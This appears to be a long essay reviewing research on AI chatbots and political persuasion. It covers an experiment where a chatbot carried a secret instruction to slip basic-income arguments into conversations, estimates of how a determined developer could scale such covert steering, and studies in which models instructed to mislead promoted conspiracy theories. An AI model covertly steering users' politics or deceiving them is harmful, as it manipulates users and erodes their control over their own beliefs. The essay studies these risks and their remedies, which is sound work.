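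Under the secret instruction, the chatbot was to mention basic income in passing when a conversation touched on a related subject, adding one or two sentences for or against it "as a natural continuation, not a lecture". It could do this at most once per conversation, and only if a natural opening came up. Another model checked each mention, and the system deleted a closing paragraph if the mention in it seemed forced. Participants earned $4 for every week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

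### The effect of eight weeks

The table compares each kind of persuasion with the ordinary chatbot. Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion (standard deviations) | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |
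| Typical number of words in sentences naming basic income, per persuasive conversation | 54 | 212 |

The hidden persuasion probably had some effect, but the evidence is weak. The result passed the researchers' preregistered test, which checked only for movement in the intended direction, but the confidence interval reaches down to zero. The estimate for the hypothetical vote is compatible with no change. The researchers also asked about basic income in seven weekly surveys during the experiment and detected no effect in any of them, nor any sign of an effect growing over the weeks.

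The timing of the surveys favours the open conversation in this comparison. Participants gave their opinions straight after it, while someone in the hidden persuasion group might have last read a sentence about basic income weeks before the final survey.

### Why the message did so little

One reason for the small effect is that many people never received the message. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the people it was supposed to influence. To give it more chances to raise the subject, the researchers then gave all three groups a daily economic news story and suggested topics about money and the economy. By the end, 60% had seen at least one mention. Participants had about 65 conversations each, and basic income came up in about 3.4% of them, or roughly two per person.

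Some of those mentions weren't persuasive, because the chatbot hedged or failed to argue its assigned side. Among people who completed the final survey, the secret instruction raised the share who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot did argue that side by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected only those people, their average shift was:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.067 standard deviations

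Velez and colleagues used unrounded figures and got 0.068 (confidence interval 0 to 0.136), which is still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

Low exposure explains only part of the gap. If everyone who received the hidden message had moved as much as people in the open conversation, the average effect would have been 0.36 × 0.51, or about 0.18 standard deviations, roughly half the effect of the open conversation. The actual effect was about a fifth of that because the hidden message was also weaker.

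A sentence or two about basic income at the end of an answer about household budgets gives a reader little to think about. The open conversation contained about four times as many words on the subject, and the chatbot could answer objections. Mentioning basic income more often did not obviously make the chatbot more persuasive. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict how many chances they would give the chatbot to bring it up. The third of participants with the most predicted chances went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78 in the lowest third, but their opinions did not change any more.

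The effect may also have faded quickly. Among people who had given the chatbot a chance to influence them within 24 hours of the final survey, the shift was 0.099 standard deviations, almost three times the overall figure. Among those who had done so in the previous week, it was 0.059. This is only tentative evidence, because the researchers ran the analysis after seeing the main result, and people who discuss money the day before a survey may differ from others in relevant ways.

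A preliminary trial on the same service shows that a hidden instruction can work much better when people are already discussing the subject. In July, the researchers paid participants to talk to the chatbot about social media. For half of them, the chatbot had secret instructions to present social media as good for mental health, avoid bringing up harms, and steer web searches towards favourable evidence. The other half got a balanced account. The one-sided chatbot moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, about half the effect of the open conversation on basic income. The effect was 0.10 after three weeks and 0.03 after nine, when it was no longer distinguishable from zero.

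The persuasion was weak mainly because the chatbot had to fit its argument into conversations about something else, not because it was covert.

### What users noticed

People in the hidden persuasion group were slightly more likely than users of the ordinary chatbot to feel that their chatbot was trying to persuade them (0.13 standard deviations) and that it was biased (0.12). Each difference was about the same as if one person in eight had raised their rating by one point on a five-point scale. The open conversation raised the same ratings by 1.55 and 1.28 standard deviations.

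They were also a little less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that tried hidden persuasion could lose customers. That is plausible, but these differences only just reached statistical significance after a correction for the number of questions. This group trusted the chatbot as much as the other groups did and sent it about as many messages. Because they were paid to use it, though, we can't tell from the number of messages whether ordinary customers would have left.

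The researchers could detect a suspicion this faint only because they had a comparison group. A person at home has no unaltered version of the chatbot to compare with their own. If one user in eight found it slightly more biased than before, their complaints would hardly stand out among those every popular chatbot attracts. But a commercial chatbot has millions of users, and any of them who notices a strange sentence about basic income can post it publicly.

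### Reaching people and convincing them

The political scientist John Zaller described persuasion in 1992 as a process with two steps. People must first receive a message, and then they must accept it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, applied this idea to chatbots. In its simplest form, it is a multiplication:

average effect on everyone = share of people who receive the message × average effect on those who receive it

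Most experiments on chatbots measure only the second part, because researchers pay participants to receive the message. In a 2026 paper in the Journal of Experimental Political Science, Chen and colleagues also estimated the first part for a political campaign.

Two initial survey experiments involving more than 10,000 Americans found that conversations with the Claude models of the time were about as persuasive as campaign-style videos. In the first experiment, the conversations and the videos each raised support for giving illegal immigrants lower college fees by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 of those points remained five weeks later.

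The researchers then calculated the cost of winning one vote by each method. For videos, they used YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip, which cost about 5 cents per view. People pay less attention to an advertisement at home than in a survey, so the researchers assumed that it would have only 1% of the lasting effect measured in the survey, or 0.05 percentage points. That is 0.0005 votes per view, so each vote would cost $100.

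In a test of how easily people could be recruited to a political conversation with a chatbot, an advertisement on Meta's platforms produced 55 conversations for about $200, or $3.68 each including the cost of running the model. A version offering people $1 to take part cost $2.64 per conversation, and recruiting through Prolific cost about $2.39. If each conversation had the full 5-point effect, a vote would cost between $48 and $74. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) gives the range in the published version as $48 to $75.

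The chatbot looks cheaper only because the researchers treated the two methods differently. The 1% figure was the lowest guess from the 12 experts they consulted, and the median guess was 14%. With the median, an advertisement would win a vote for about $7, far less than with a chatbot. Chen and colleagues also credited the chatbot with the full effect measured in the survey, although they acknowledge that paid participants seemed more persuadable than the people who came through Meta.

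The more reliable finding is that few people want such a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement with the $1 offer, only 73 wrote at least two messages in a conversation. The researchers estimate that a campaign would win only about 57,000 votes by showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults. Prolific had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough to win 5,500 votes.

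A developer doesn't have this problem, because people already use its chatbot. The next table compares the effects of the campaign methods and the hidden instruction about basic income, in percentage points.

| Method | Share of people who receive the message | Effect on those who receive it | Average effect on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | 100% of viewers | 0.05 | 0.05 |
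| Chatbot promoted on Meta with a $1 reward | 0.9% of people who saw the advertisement | 5 | 0.04 |
| Hidden instruction in a chatbot people already use | 51% of users | About 2 | 1 |

These figures concern different issues and rest on different assumptions, and the estimate for the hidden instruction could easily be zero. But the table shows why a developer might have more influence than a campaign with the same technology. The developer can add a paragraph to a system prompt at almost no cost and reach people who would never click on a political advertisement.

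Better models, such as the newer ones that Chen and colleagues found more persuasive than campaign advertisements, would increase the effect of each political conversation but wouldn't make anyone more willing to start one.

Under the same model, a developer would need open conversations with only about 5% of users to match eight weeks of hidden persuasion. One open conversation moved the hypothetical vote by 21 points, and the hidden persuasion moved it by 1. If 1 user in 21 had the open conversation and nobody else changed their mind, the average would also move by 1 point.

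That 5% estimate is very uncertain. The developer would need about 18% of users to have the open conversation if the effect of the hidden persuasion were at the top of its interval, 3.7 points, and none if it were at the bottom. Calculating from the shifts in standard deviations, which the researchers measured more precisely, gives about 9%, with a range from 0 to 19%.

### How often people discuss politics with chatbots

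Whether a developer could find that many willing users depends on how often politics comes up. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in late September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, broadly defined to include research for work and questions about government services. Only 0.51% were about elections or voting, and in 0.01% the user asked whom or what to vote for.

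*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an earlier analysis from the newsletter Free Systems, found a similar pattern in data that Anthropic had released for April and May. Politics and public records made up about 0.5% of American conversations, ranking 66th out of 189 subjects, level with home furnishing. That share is much lower than Anthropic's 5.75% because it counts only conversations mainly about politics. Nearly half of the political conversations ended in an explanation, and only 3% ended in advice or a recommendation.

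Individual users discuss politics more often than these percentages suggest, because each person has many conversations. Participants in the basic income experiment had about 65 in eight weeks. If political subjects were spread evenly among users, someone with 65 conversations would have a 28% chance of at least one about elections, but less than a 1% chance of asking how to vote. However, political conversations are probably concentrated among people who follow politics closely, who are often the hardest to persuade.

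People talk to chatbots about politics more around elections. In the Free Systems analysis, the share of conversations that were political rose by about a fifth in the eight states that held primaries in May, compared with 22 states that voted later. The increase was much larger by Election Day in November. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10% of American conversations with Claude that day touched on politics, and more than 5% were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the September share.

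Most of those people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood on an issue. But in less prominent contests, including judicial races and ballot measures, they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them weigh the options or decide. Voters often know little about the candidates in such races and have no party label to guide them, so a slanted answer might meet little resistance.

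Before the election, NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) also reported that some voters were asking AI to research their ballots and even to choose their candidates. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a liberal Democrat who wanted to keep a Republican, Spencer Pratt, from becoming mayor of Los Angeles. She asked Claude for strategic voting options, and it advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over another candidate, Nithya Raman. Claude was responding to her stated aim, but a developer that favoured a candidate could use such requests to steer voters.

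Stories like hers can't show how common the habit is, and Anthropic's figures cover only Claude, which far fewer Americans use than ChatGPT. Claude's users most often ask about business and schoolwork, so they may discuss politics less than other people do. Pew found that 13% of American adults get news from chatbots, which suggests that a sizeable minority regularly discuss current affairs with them.

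### What a more determined company could do

Velez and colleagues take their results as evidence that a company would struggle to persuade people both effectively and secretly. The experiment supports this for the method they tested, in which the developer uses the system prompt to add a few cautious sentences about one policy, but a company could choose other methods.

A company could be less cautious than the researchers were. Their classifier found possible openings in about 18 conversations per participant, and the chatbot mentioned basic income in only 11% of them. Some of those openings were probably poor, but a company could instruct its chatbot to use more of them or to argue at greater length. The drawback is that this would raise more suspicion. The researchers tested part of this drawback by generating replies to real opening messages under the openly persuasive instruction. A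 reward model trained on people's preferences scored these replies 0.41 standard deviations lower than the discreet ones.

A company could also steer users on many subjects at once. During the experiment, only 0.04% of conversations concerned abortion and 0.3% concerned immigration, so a company that cared about just one of these subjects would rarely get a chance to influence users on it. A general lean to the left or right could affect the answer whenever politics came up. The chatbot wouldn't have to change the subject, and the social media trial suggests that a one-sided answer has more effect when the user is already interested. But a general lean would also appear in many more answers, where outsiders could find it.

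A third option is to train a model to persuade. The experiment used commercial models that nobody had trained for this purpose. Suppose such training made each message half as persuasive again, a bigger improvement than an OpenAI update brought to GPT-4o, and the chatbot reached 90% of users instead of 51%. The average effect would be:

0.068 × 1.5 × 0.9 ≈ 0.09 standard deviations

That is a quarter of the effect of one open conversation. If the true effect on each person reached were at the top of its confidence interval, it would be about half the effect of an open conversation. These are guesses about a system nobody has tested, but they suggest that training could make a barely measurable effect clear without making hidden persuasion as powerful as an open argument.

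Years of use would add to the effect only if new persuasion arrived faster than the old persuasion faded. In the social media trial, about 60% of the effect remained after three weeks, a loss of roughly 16% a week. If a chatbot kept mentioning a policy at a steady rate and the effect of each mention faded at that speed, the total effect would level off. It would reach about three-quarters of its maximum after eight weeks, and further years of use would increase it by only about a third.

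This calculation assumes that a mention in the fifth year is no more convincing than one in the first month. People who trusted the service before the hidden persuasion began did shift more than those who didn't, by 0.060 standard deviations compared with 0.021, but the difference could easily be chance. A chatbot that someone has relied on for years for help with things like their tax return and their child's rash, and that has been right, might persuade them more than one they have used for a month, but an eight-week experiment can't measure that.

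Some features of the experiment made persuasion easier than it would be in practice. Participants had little reason to defend their views on basic income, the payments encouraged them to talk to the chatbot more than they otherwise might have, and the news stories and suggested topics gave it more chances to persuade them. But the consent form made persuasion harder by warning participants that they might encounter persuasive information. Ordinary users get no such warning and may be less guarded. Fewer than one in 1,000 of the voters invited enrolled, and those who stayed were more often Democrats and more politically engaged than voters in general.

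Even a 1-point shift could decide a close vote. Suppose ten million people vote in a referendum on basic income, four million of them use the same chatbot, and half of those users oppose the side its developer favours. If the chatbot changed the votes of 1% of those two million opponents, 20,000 people would switch sides. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, so the margin would move by 40,000 votes, or 0.4% of the total. This would reverse the result only if the margin were smaller than 0.4%. If the effect were at the top of the confidence interval, the chatbot could reverse a margin of almost 1.5%, and if it were at the bottom, the chatbot would change nothing.

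A company would probably find it harder to sway voters in a presidential election, where most people have firm views and hear from both sides every day, than in a little-known judicial race or ballot measure. Voters look for help with these lesser-known contests shortly before they vote, so even a short-lived effect could last until they cast their ballots.

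## Why might this influence harm democracy?

A chatbot that moves a vote by one percentage point will seldom change who wins, but democratic theorists also care about how people form their opinions and who holds power over them. Their four main concerns are the exchange of reasons between citizens, each person's control over their own beliefs, freedom from unchecked power, and the variety of views in circulation. Evidence that answers one of these concerns may not answer the others.

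### Reasons from a speaker that can't answer for them

Supporters of deliberative democracy hold that political decisions are legitimate only if citizens can justify them to one another. *Generative AI and the Future of Democratic Citizenship* (Formosa, Kashyap and Sahebi, 2024) explains that citizens therefore have to exchange reasons, be honest and treat one another as equals. In the best-known version of this view, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that people who speak to reach an understanding make three claims at once: that what they say is true, that it is right by shared norms, and that they mean it. A listener can challenge any of these claims, and the speaker must then justify it. Habermas contrasted this with strategic action, in which a speaker uses words only as a means to a goal.

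Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, argues that a chatbot can't be a partner in such an exchange because it has no experience of the world to check claims against, no standing as a fellow citizen, and no feelings to be sincere about. It also can't revise the rules it works under. If its developer bans a word, the chatbot can't use the word or contest the ban. When a chatbot argues for rent control, only the user can reconsider their view, whereas a neighbour making the same case may change her own mind and may have to face the user again next week.

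The argument has two premises: that legitimacy depends on an exchange between people who are accountable for what they say, and that chatbots take up enough of this exchange to matter. The second premise is doubtful for now, because only a small share of people's conversations with chatbots seem to be about politics, even if that share rises around elections.

Monti also warns of "linguistic value capture". The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses "value capture" to describe what happens when a person with rich or half-formed values meets a ready-made version of them and lets it take over their thinking. For example, someone might take up walking for pleasure and end up caring only about their step count. Monti worries that a chatbot could do this through its vocabulary. If the most popular chatbots always discussed housing in terms of supply and never fairness, their users might come to judge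 housing policy that way too. Monti offers no measurements of this effect, and the closest evidence comes from the experiments with biased writing assistants.

A critic could reply that an encyclopedia can't answer for itself either, yet people learn from it without any harm to democracy, and that a chatbot that presents accurate evidence respects the listener by leaving her to weigh it. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) provides some support for this view. In the study, a chatbot argued against conspiracy theories that people believed. Replacing the conversation with a single message written for each person did not substantially reduce the effect. People were apparently persuaded by content that a well-researched letter could have contained.

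But accurate evidence can still mislead if someone has selected it to favour one side, and chatbots told to be more persuasive tend to become less accurate. Readers of an encyclopedia can at least find out who published it and complain. Chatbot users can do the same if the developer discloses its instructions to the chatbot. Monti's argument is therefore more convincing when it is about the developer, because people who know that an answer about rent control is slanted can hold the developer to account for it, but not the chatbot.

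### Leaving the comparison to a chatbot

Epistemic agency is a person's control over how they form and revise their beliefs. A voter who reads two newspapers that disagree has to decide which one to believe. A chatbot can compare them for her and give her a conclusion. If she gets used to this, she may stop comparing sources herself, and eventually she may not be able to tell when the chatbot is wrong.

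Formosa and colleagues cite a warning that as AI-written text becomes more human-like, people are more likely to rely on it without checking it. Yazan and colleagues recorded which pages people opened and found that some people don't check. But everyone in that study had a chatbot, so it can't show that chatbots make people check less than they used to.

Some theorists think delegating politics to a chatbot would be a loss even if the chatbot made no mistakes. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) point to an old idea that taking part in political life is good in itself because it develops civic virtue, which people can't develop by leaving politics to a machine.

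But people have always delegated much of this work. Few voters read bills. They follow a party, a trade union or a friend who keeps up with the news. Someone with a dozen judicial contests on her ballot and one free evening may have to either ask a chatbot or guess, and asking could give her more control over what she believes. Formosa and colleagues also expect chatbots to help people test their own arguments and understand opposing ones. This might most help people who lose out in debates because they find it hard to put a case into words.

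Delegation is safer when people know whom they are trusting. A union member knows what the union wants and can discount its advice on wages accordingly. Chatbot users usually don't know which way the developer leans, if at all, and when a chatbot has been right about recipes and tax forms, they have little reason to find out. To test how serious this problem is, researchers would have to follow people for years and record how many sources they consult. The field experiment on basic income was much shorter and measured opinions, not habits.

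### A power that nobody has to use

The philosopher Philip Pettit defined domination in 1997 as "the capacity to interfere on an arbitrary basis" in choices that another person is in a position to make. The classic example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give a cruel order, but he could give one at any time, so on this view the slave is unfree even when nobody interferes with him.

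Monti applies the definition to the companies that control chatbots. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Developers can change what millions of people read about politics.
2. They can do so at their own discretion, without the consent of the people affected.
3. People who live under such a power are less free, even if its holder never abuses it.

The first two premises are easy to support, as the changes to Grok's instructions showed. OpenAI and Anthropic promise to be even-handed, but they wrote those promises themselves and can rewrite them. The third premise is philosophical, and people who think that only actual interference reduces freedom will reject it.

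A company can dominate people through a power it never uses, so the argument from domination needs no proof that any company has steered its users. It does need evidence that a company could steer them, because a power that doesn't work can't dominate anyone. The field experiment suggests that covert steering influences hardly anyone. If so, a developer has only a little power over voters, despite its great power over what its chatbot says.

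For Pettit, power is arbitrary when somebody can use it as they please. Nobody chooses the random variation in how chatbots use moral language, so Monti stretches the idea too far by counting this variation as part of what makes chatbots' influence arbitrary.

Newspaper owners and broadcasters have long had similar influence over what people believe. After the 1992 British general election, The Sun boasted on its front page that it had won the election for the Conservatives. One objection is that democracy survived powerful newspaper owners, so it isn't clear why a chatbot company should be treated as a greater danger.

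But democracies have also limited the power of the media. *Epistemic Subordination* (Abiri and Towfigh, 2026) discusses *Centro Europa 7 v. Italy*, a 2012 case about a company that won a national television licence but went for years without frequencies to broadcast on. The European Court of Human Rights held that democracy required not only formal access to the airwaves but also programmes that, as a whole, reflected the variety of opinions in society. The history of the media is therefore as much a precedent for limiting such power as for tolerating it. The Sun's readers and rivals could also see which side it was on, whereas a chatbot gives its answers in private.

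To be consistent, anyone who objects to developers' unused power over opinion must also object to that of press barons, and Pettit's followers can easily do so. A better defence of developers is that their users can leave. A slave can't walk away from his master, but someone who distrusts ChatGPT can open Gemini within a minute. This limits a developer's power over users who notice that something is wrong, but it does less to protect those who don't notice, or people who never use a chatbot but live under laws that its users helped to choose.

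### Fewer views in circulation

American and European legal thinkers have both argued that democracy needs a real variety of views. Abiri and Towfigh quote the scholar Cass Sunstein, who wanted citizens to have "unanticipated, unchosen exposures" to diverse topics and ideas. They argue that language models work against such exposure by making the majority's way of thinking the default.

In their account, models learn mostly from internet text, which is largely English and Western. Training compresses this text into billions of numbers, and nobody can separate out a particular source afterward. Later adjustments change a model's output but not the information it learned in training. A religious school can choose its library books, but it can't afford the hundreds of millions of dollars needed to train a model, so if it uses AI for its lessons, it takes on the model's assumptions too.

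*Large Language Models as Instruments of Power* (Chaudhary and Penn, 2024) draws on the linguist Uwe Poerksen, who described how French revolutionaries tried to make the nation's language uniform as part of making the nation itself uniform. This example shows that standard language has served political ends before, but it doesn't show how much today's models narrow debate.

*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) found that models' answers varied less than people's. Models answered the same questionnaires as members of 12 citizens' assemblies, on subjects such as climate policy and healthcare. The average distance between answers within a group was 18.8 for people and about 6.5 for groups of five models. Most of the model groups contained five copies of one model, so some similarity is expected. But in groups that mixed models from different companies, the average distance was still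 only about 9.5, half the distance between people.

Rival chatbots can help keep one another in check. A user who doubts one chatbot's answer can ask another, and reporters compared Grok with other chatbots to help show how far it had been slanted. But if, as this result suggests, models from different companies resemble one another more than people do, agreement among three chatbots is weaker confirmation than agreement among three people. If companies instead made openly partisan chatbots and users picked the one they agreed with, each user would encounter fewer views, even though chatbots as a whole would express more.

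Flechtner's results also suggest that the narrowing is reversible. When each model received a viewpoint based on the answers of real assembly members, the average distance rose to 27.7, well above the human figure, so models can express a wide range of opinions when asked to. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, by Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, also discusses evidence that models acquire much of their political lean in post-training. Developers could therefore widen the range, at least in part, but they would have to do it carefully because models that imitate a group of people often produce a caricature.

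### Which arguments need large effects?

Summerfield and colleagues argue that even weak biases could shift the distribution of political beliefs when so many people use the same models. This is their reply to a possible objection to all four arguments, that small effects can't change much. For beliefs to shift in this way, the biases would have to push in the same direction and their effects would have to last.

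The objection is a good reason to doubt that a chatbot will swing a national election, but it weakens the other arguments much less, because most of them don't depend on how much people's opinions change.

| Ground of concern | Does it need large shifts in opinion? | What it needs instead | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election results | Yes, except in close contests | – | More field tests that find tiny effects |
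| Deliberation | No | Chatbots replace much political talk between people | Users who take what they learn into discussions with others |
| Epistemic agency | No | People compare sources less as they rely on chatbots more | Long studies in which checking stays the same |
| Domination | No, but steering must be able to work | Developers can steer at will | Outside checks on developers, or strong evidence that steering fails |
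| Pluralism | No | Popular models give similar answers, and few users look further | More variety in default answers |

### Chatbots that correct false beliefs

Chatbots' ability to persuade can also serve democracy. In experiments that Costello, Pennycook and Rand published in 2024, Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and gave their reasons. A chatbot then argued against it over three rounds of messages. According to Summerfield and colleagues, such conversations reduced belief by up to 20%, and the effect could last for two months. This was surprising because many researchers had assumed that briefly presenting facts couldn't durably change committed believers' minds.

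*Just the Facts* investigates why it worked. In two further experiments with 2,193 people, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The effect was not substantially weaker when they told participants in advance that the chatbot would try to change their minds, presented the conversation as a debate, or told the chatbot to keep its answers short, which halved their length. It weakened substantially only when they told the chatbot to persuade people without using evidence or arguments. Costello and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's advantage is the breadth of its knowledge. A human expert may know the evidence about the moon landings, but not about every other theory someone might bring up.

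This study is the best available evidence that a chatbot can change political beliefs while respecting the people who hold them. The chatbot relied on evidence, and it persuaded participants even when they knew its purpose.

Conversations with a chatbot can also reduce belief in new conspiracy theories. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes experiments soon after two crises, including the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Conversations of about seven minutes reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories about the events and their suspicions of a cover-up. But the conversations did not make people in the Kirk experiment less likely to see a conspiracy behind a later mass shooting, and there was only weak evidence that they reduced belief in other popular theories.

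Chatbots can also use the same technique to increase belief in conspiracy theories. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that leading models did this when researchers told them to mislead people. But very large changes of mind were more common when the chatbot argued against a theory than when it argued for one. When the researchers immediately corrected the false claims, people typically ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. One model also refused to mislead people in the large majority of cases.

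These results suggest that honest chatbots could counter the influence of dishonest ones if both reach the same people. Outside an experiment, someone who has talked to a misleading chatbot may never see a correction. People who believe in a conspiracy theory would also have to be willing to discuss it with a chatbot that disagrees, which researchers paid these participants to do.

### Easing hostility between parties

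*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin et al., 2026) tested whether chatbots could make political opponents dislike each other less. In the study, 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each chose an issue they cared about and discussed it with a chatbot, which played a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them.

Before the conversation, people felt 47.5 points warmer towards their own party than towards the other one. Talking to someone from the other party who agreed with them narrowed this gap by 5.3 points, or 11%, compared with talking to someone from their own party who agreed. This was mostly because people felt warmer towards the other party. Talking to someone from their own party who disagreed narrowed the gap by 3.1 points, or 7%, but mainly because people liked their own party less, which may not be an improvement.

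At least a month later, the effects on hostility had disappeared. Participants had also found the conversations that defied their expectations less satisfying, so a company that wants to please its users has little reason to offer them. Kim and colleagues see the chatbot as a tool for studying hostility rather than a cure for it.

### The Habermas Machine

A more ambitious proposal is to have AI help groups of citizens find common ground. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system for this and named it the Habermas Machine. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* explains how it works:

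1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a number of statements that the whole group might accept.
3. A reward model predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. The system counts these predicted rankings as votes in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the winning draft or drafts.
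5. Members criticise the winning statement, and the system repeats the process to produce a revised version.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested an AI mediator with 5,734 participants in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). People preferred its statements to those of human mediators and considered them clearer and less biased. The preference was modest. Participants chose the AI's statement over the human mediator's 56% of the time, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Lessons learned using AI can help groups find common ground*. More importantly, disagreement fell in groups that used the system but not in groups that held a discussion without a mediator. The revised statements also gave minority opinions slightly more weight than their share of the group.

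The system is attractive mainly because it writes a statement in seconds, while human mediators need several minutes. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, note that a typical citizens' assembly has 50 to 200 members, a tiny fraction of the people its recommendations would affect. They want AI to summarise contributions, translate and keep discussions civil, so that many thousands of people could take part.

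Lazar and Manuali doubt that AI-written consensus statements would help much in real politics. The statements may win approval because they are vague enough to hide disagreement. Participants in an experiment also have little at stake and good reason to be agreeable, unlike landlords and tenants arguing over a rent cap.

Flechtner has a different objection, which is that group members rated the machine's statements but did not debate one another directly. A high rating shows that the system found wording people could accept, but not that they had understood and answered one another's reasons. Tessler and colleagues found that people's views converged, which suggests that more than clever drafting was involved. But people can converge on an attractive statement without working through their differences.

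### Do models deliberate or only sound as if they do?

Flechtner tested whether models can deliberate in 1,980 runs. In two-thirds of the runs, groups of five models discussed the assemblies' topics, and the rest had no discussion, for comparison. The models scored 2.94 out of 4 on the usual standards of good discussion, such as giving reasons and showing respect, while people in a European deliberative poll scored 2.98.

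The results were worse on the Deliberative Reason Index, which measures whether the members of a group connect reasons to policies in a consistent way. For every pair of members, researchers calculate how closely their reasons correlate and how closely their policy preferences correlate. People who share reasons should want similar policies, and people who don't should want different ones. The index is:

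index = 1 − 2 × (average gap between the two correlations)

Suppose two people's reasons correlate at 0.7 but their preferences only at 0.3. The gap is 0.4, so their score is 0.2. If a discussion raises the correlation between their preferences to 0.6, the gap shrinks to 0.1 and their score rises to 0.8. They may still disagree about the policy, but how much they agree on it is now closer to how much they agree on the reasons.

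Deliberation raised the index by an average of 0.099 in human assemblies, but by only about 0.029 among the models, even when they had detailed instructions on how to deliberate. The models did worse on disputed moral questions than on practical ones, such as what to do about a local bridge. Discussion also brought people's views closer together, but left the models' slightly further apart. In a test with only 60 runs, Flechtner gave the models more varied viewpoints, and they adjusted their reasons to fit their preferences, whereas people tend to do the reverse.

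These results count against letting models stand in for absent citizens. They are weaker evidence about chatbots that help people deliberate, because no people took part in the models' discussions. The models are also about a year old, and none had special training for the task. Flechtner accepts that AI can be a tool, for example for translating or for prompting people to consider something they have overlooked, as long as people do the reasoning.

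Lazar and Manuali reach a similar position from democratic theory. They want to keep language models well away from formal decisions, such as votes and the procedures that replace them. People who lose a vote accept the result partly because anyone can count the ballots and see how it came about. If a model writes the decision, the losers can't inspect how it reached the result or be sure that nobody tampered with it. The Habermas Machine only partly meets this objection, because it counts votes by a known rule but a model predicts those votes.

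Lazar and Manuali see more promise in informal debate, where citizens look for information, form opinions and criticise those in power. Models could help people find their way through government services, understand a language they speak badly, or filter a social media feed without rewarding outrage. They could also argue against conspiracy theories. Lazar and Manuali did not think the models of the time were reliable enough for these jobs, but they expected that developers could fix that.

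The line between informal help and formal decisions isn't always clear. When a government asks for comments on a proposed rule, it may receive thousands, and a model could summarise them for officials. Lazar and Manuali support this in principle, but they cite a test on public comments to an American government agency in which models often made small changes that significantly altered the meaning. Civil servants make mistakes too, but their mistakes vary from person to person and partly cancel out. A single model that summarised every consultation could repeat the same slant each time.

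## What reduces the influence, and how well does it work?

The proposed remedies include warnings and lessons, which are meant to make conversations less persuasive. Design rules mostly target the human-like manner that is supposed to earn trust, while audits and laws are meant to expose or limit how developers use their control over a chatbot's answers. Researchers have tested warnings in several large experiments and found that some work, but they have tested the remedies aimed at developers much less.

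### Labels that identify the AI

The most common legal remedy is to tell people they are talking to a machine. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested this on 1,500 British adults in July 2026. Each person discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it, and everyone knew that a campaign was behind the conversation. Some saw a card marked "AI-generated" before the conversation and a banner throughout, while others saw no label.

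The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points out of 100 without the label and 13.1 with it. In every group, 98–99% of people said afterwards that they had talked to an AI, so they learned almost nothing new from the label. Nearly 30% of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one.

Labels also fail when readers would not otherwise know that an AI wrote the text. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read an argument for a policy, such as paying college athletes. Only 31% of those who saw no label guessed that an AI had written it. Almost everyone who saw an AI label believed it, yet the argument persuaded them about as much as it persuaded those who saw no label.

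### Warnings about motives

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the same label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would defend and the order to hide its goal. This halved the shift in opinion, to 6.3 points. People argued back more and thought the campaign deserved harsher penalties.

A general warning about language models can reduce a chatbot's influence, even without details about that particular chatbot. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before the conversation, some of them read a short paragraph explaining that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. Others also learned which side their chatbot would take. Across both versions, the warning reduced the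 change in opinion by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%). Naming the side added no detectable benefit.

In absolute terms, the reduction was only about 2 points out of 100, because some of the conversations moved people very little. The 48% figure may also underestimate the warning's effect. The chatbot nearly always argued against a person's starting view, so some of the change among people who saw no warning may have been regression to the mean, which no warning could prevent.

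Suspicion of political bias has a similar effect. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Others also read about links between that party and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, illustrated with a real photograph of him with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi (for Republicans) or Donald Trump (for Democrats).

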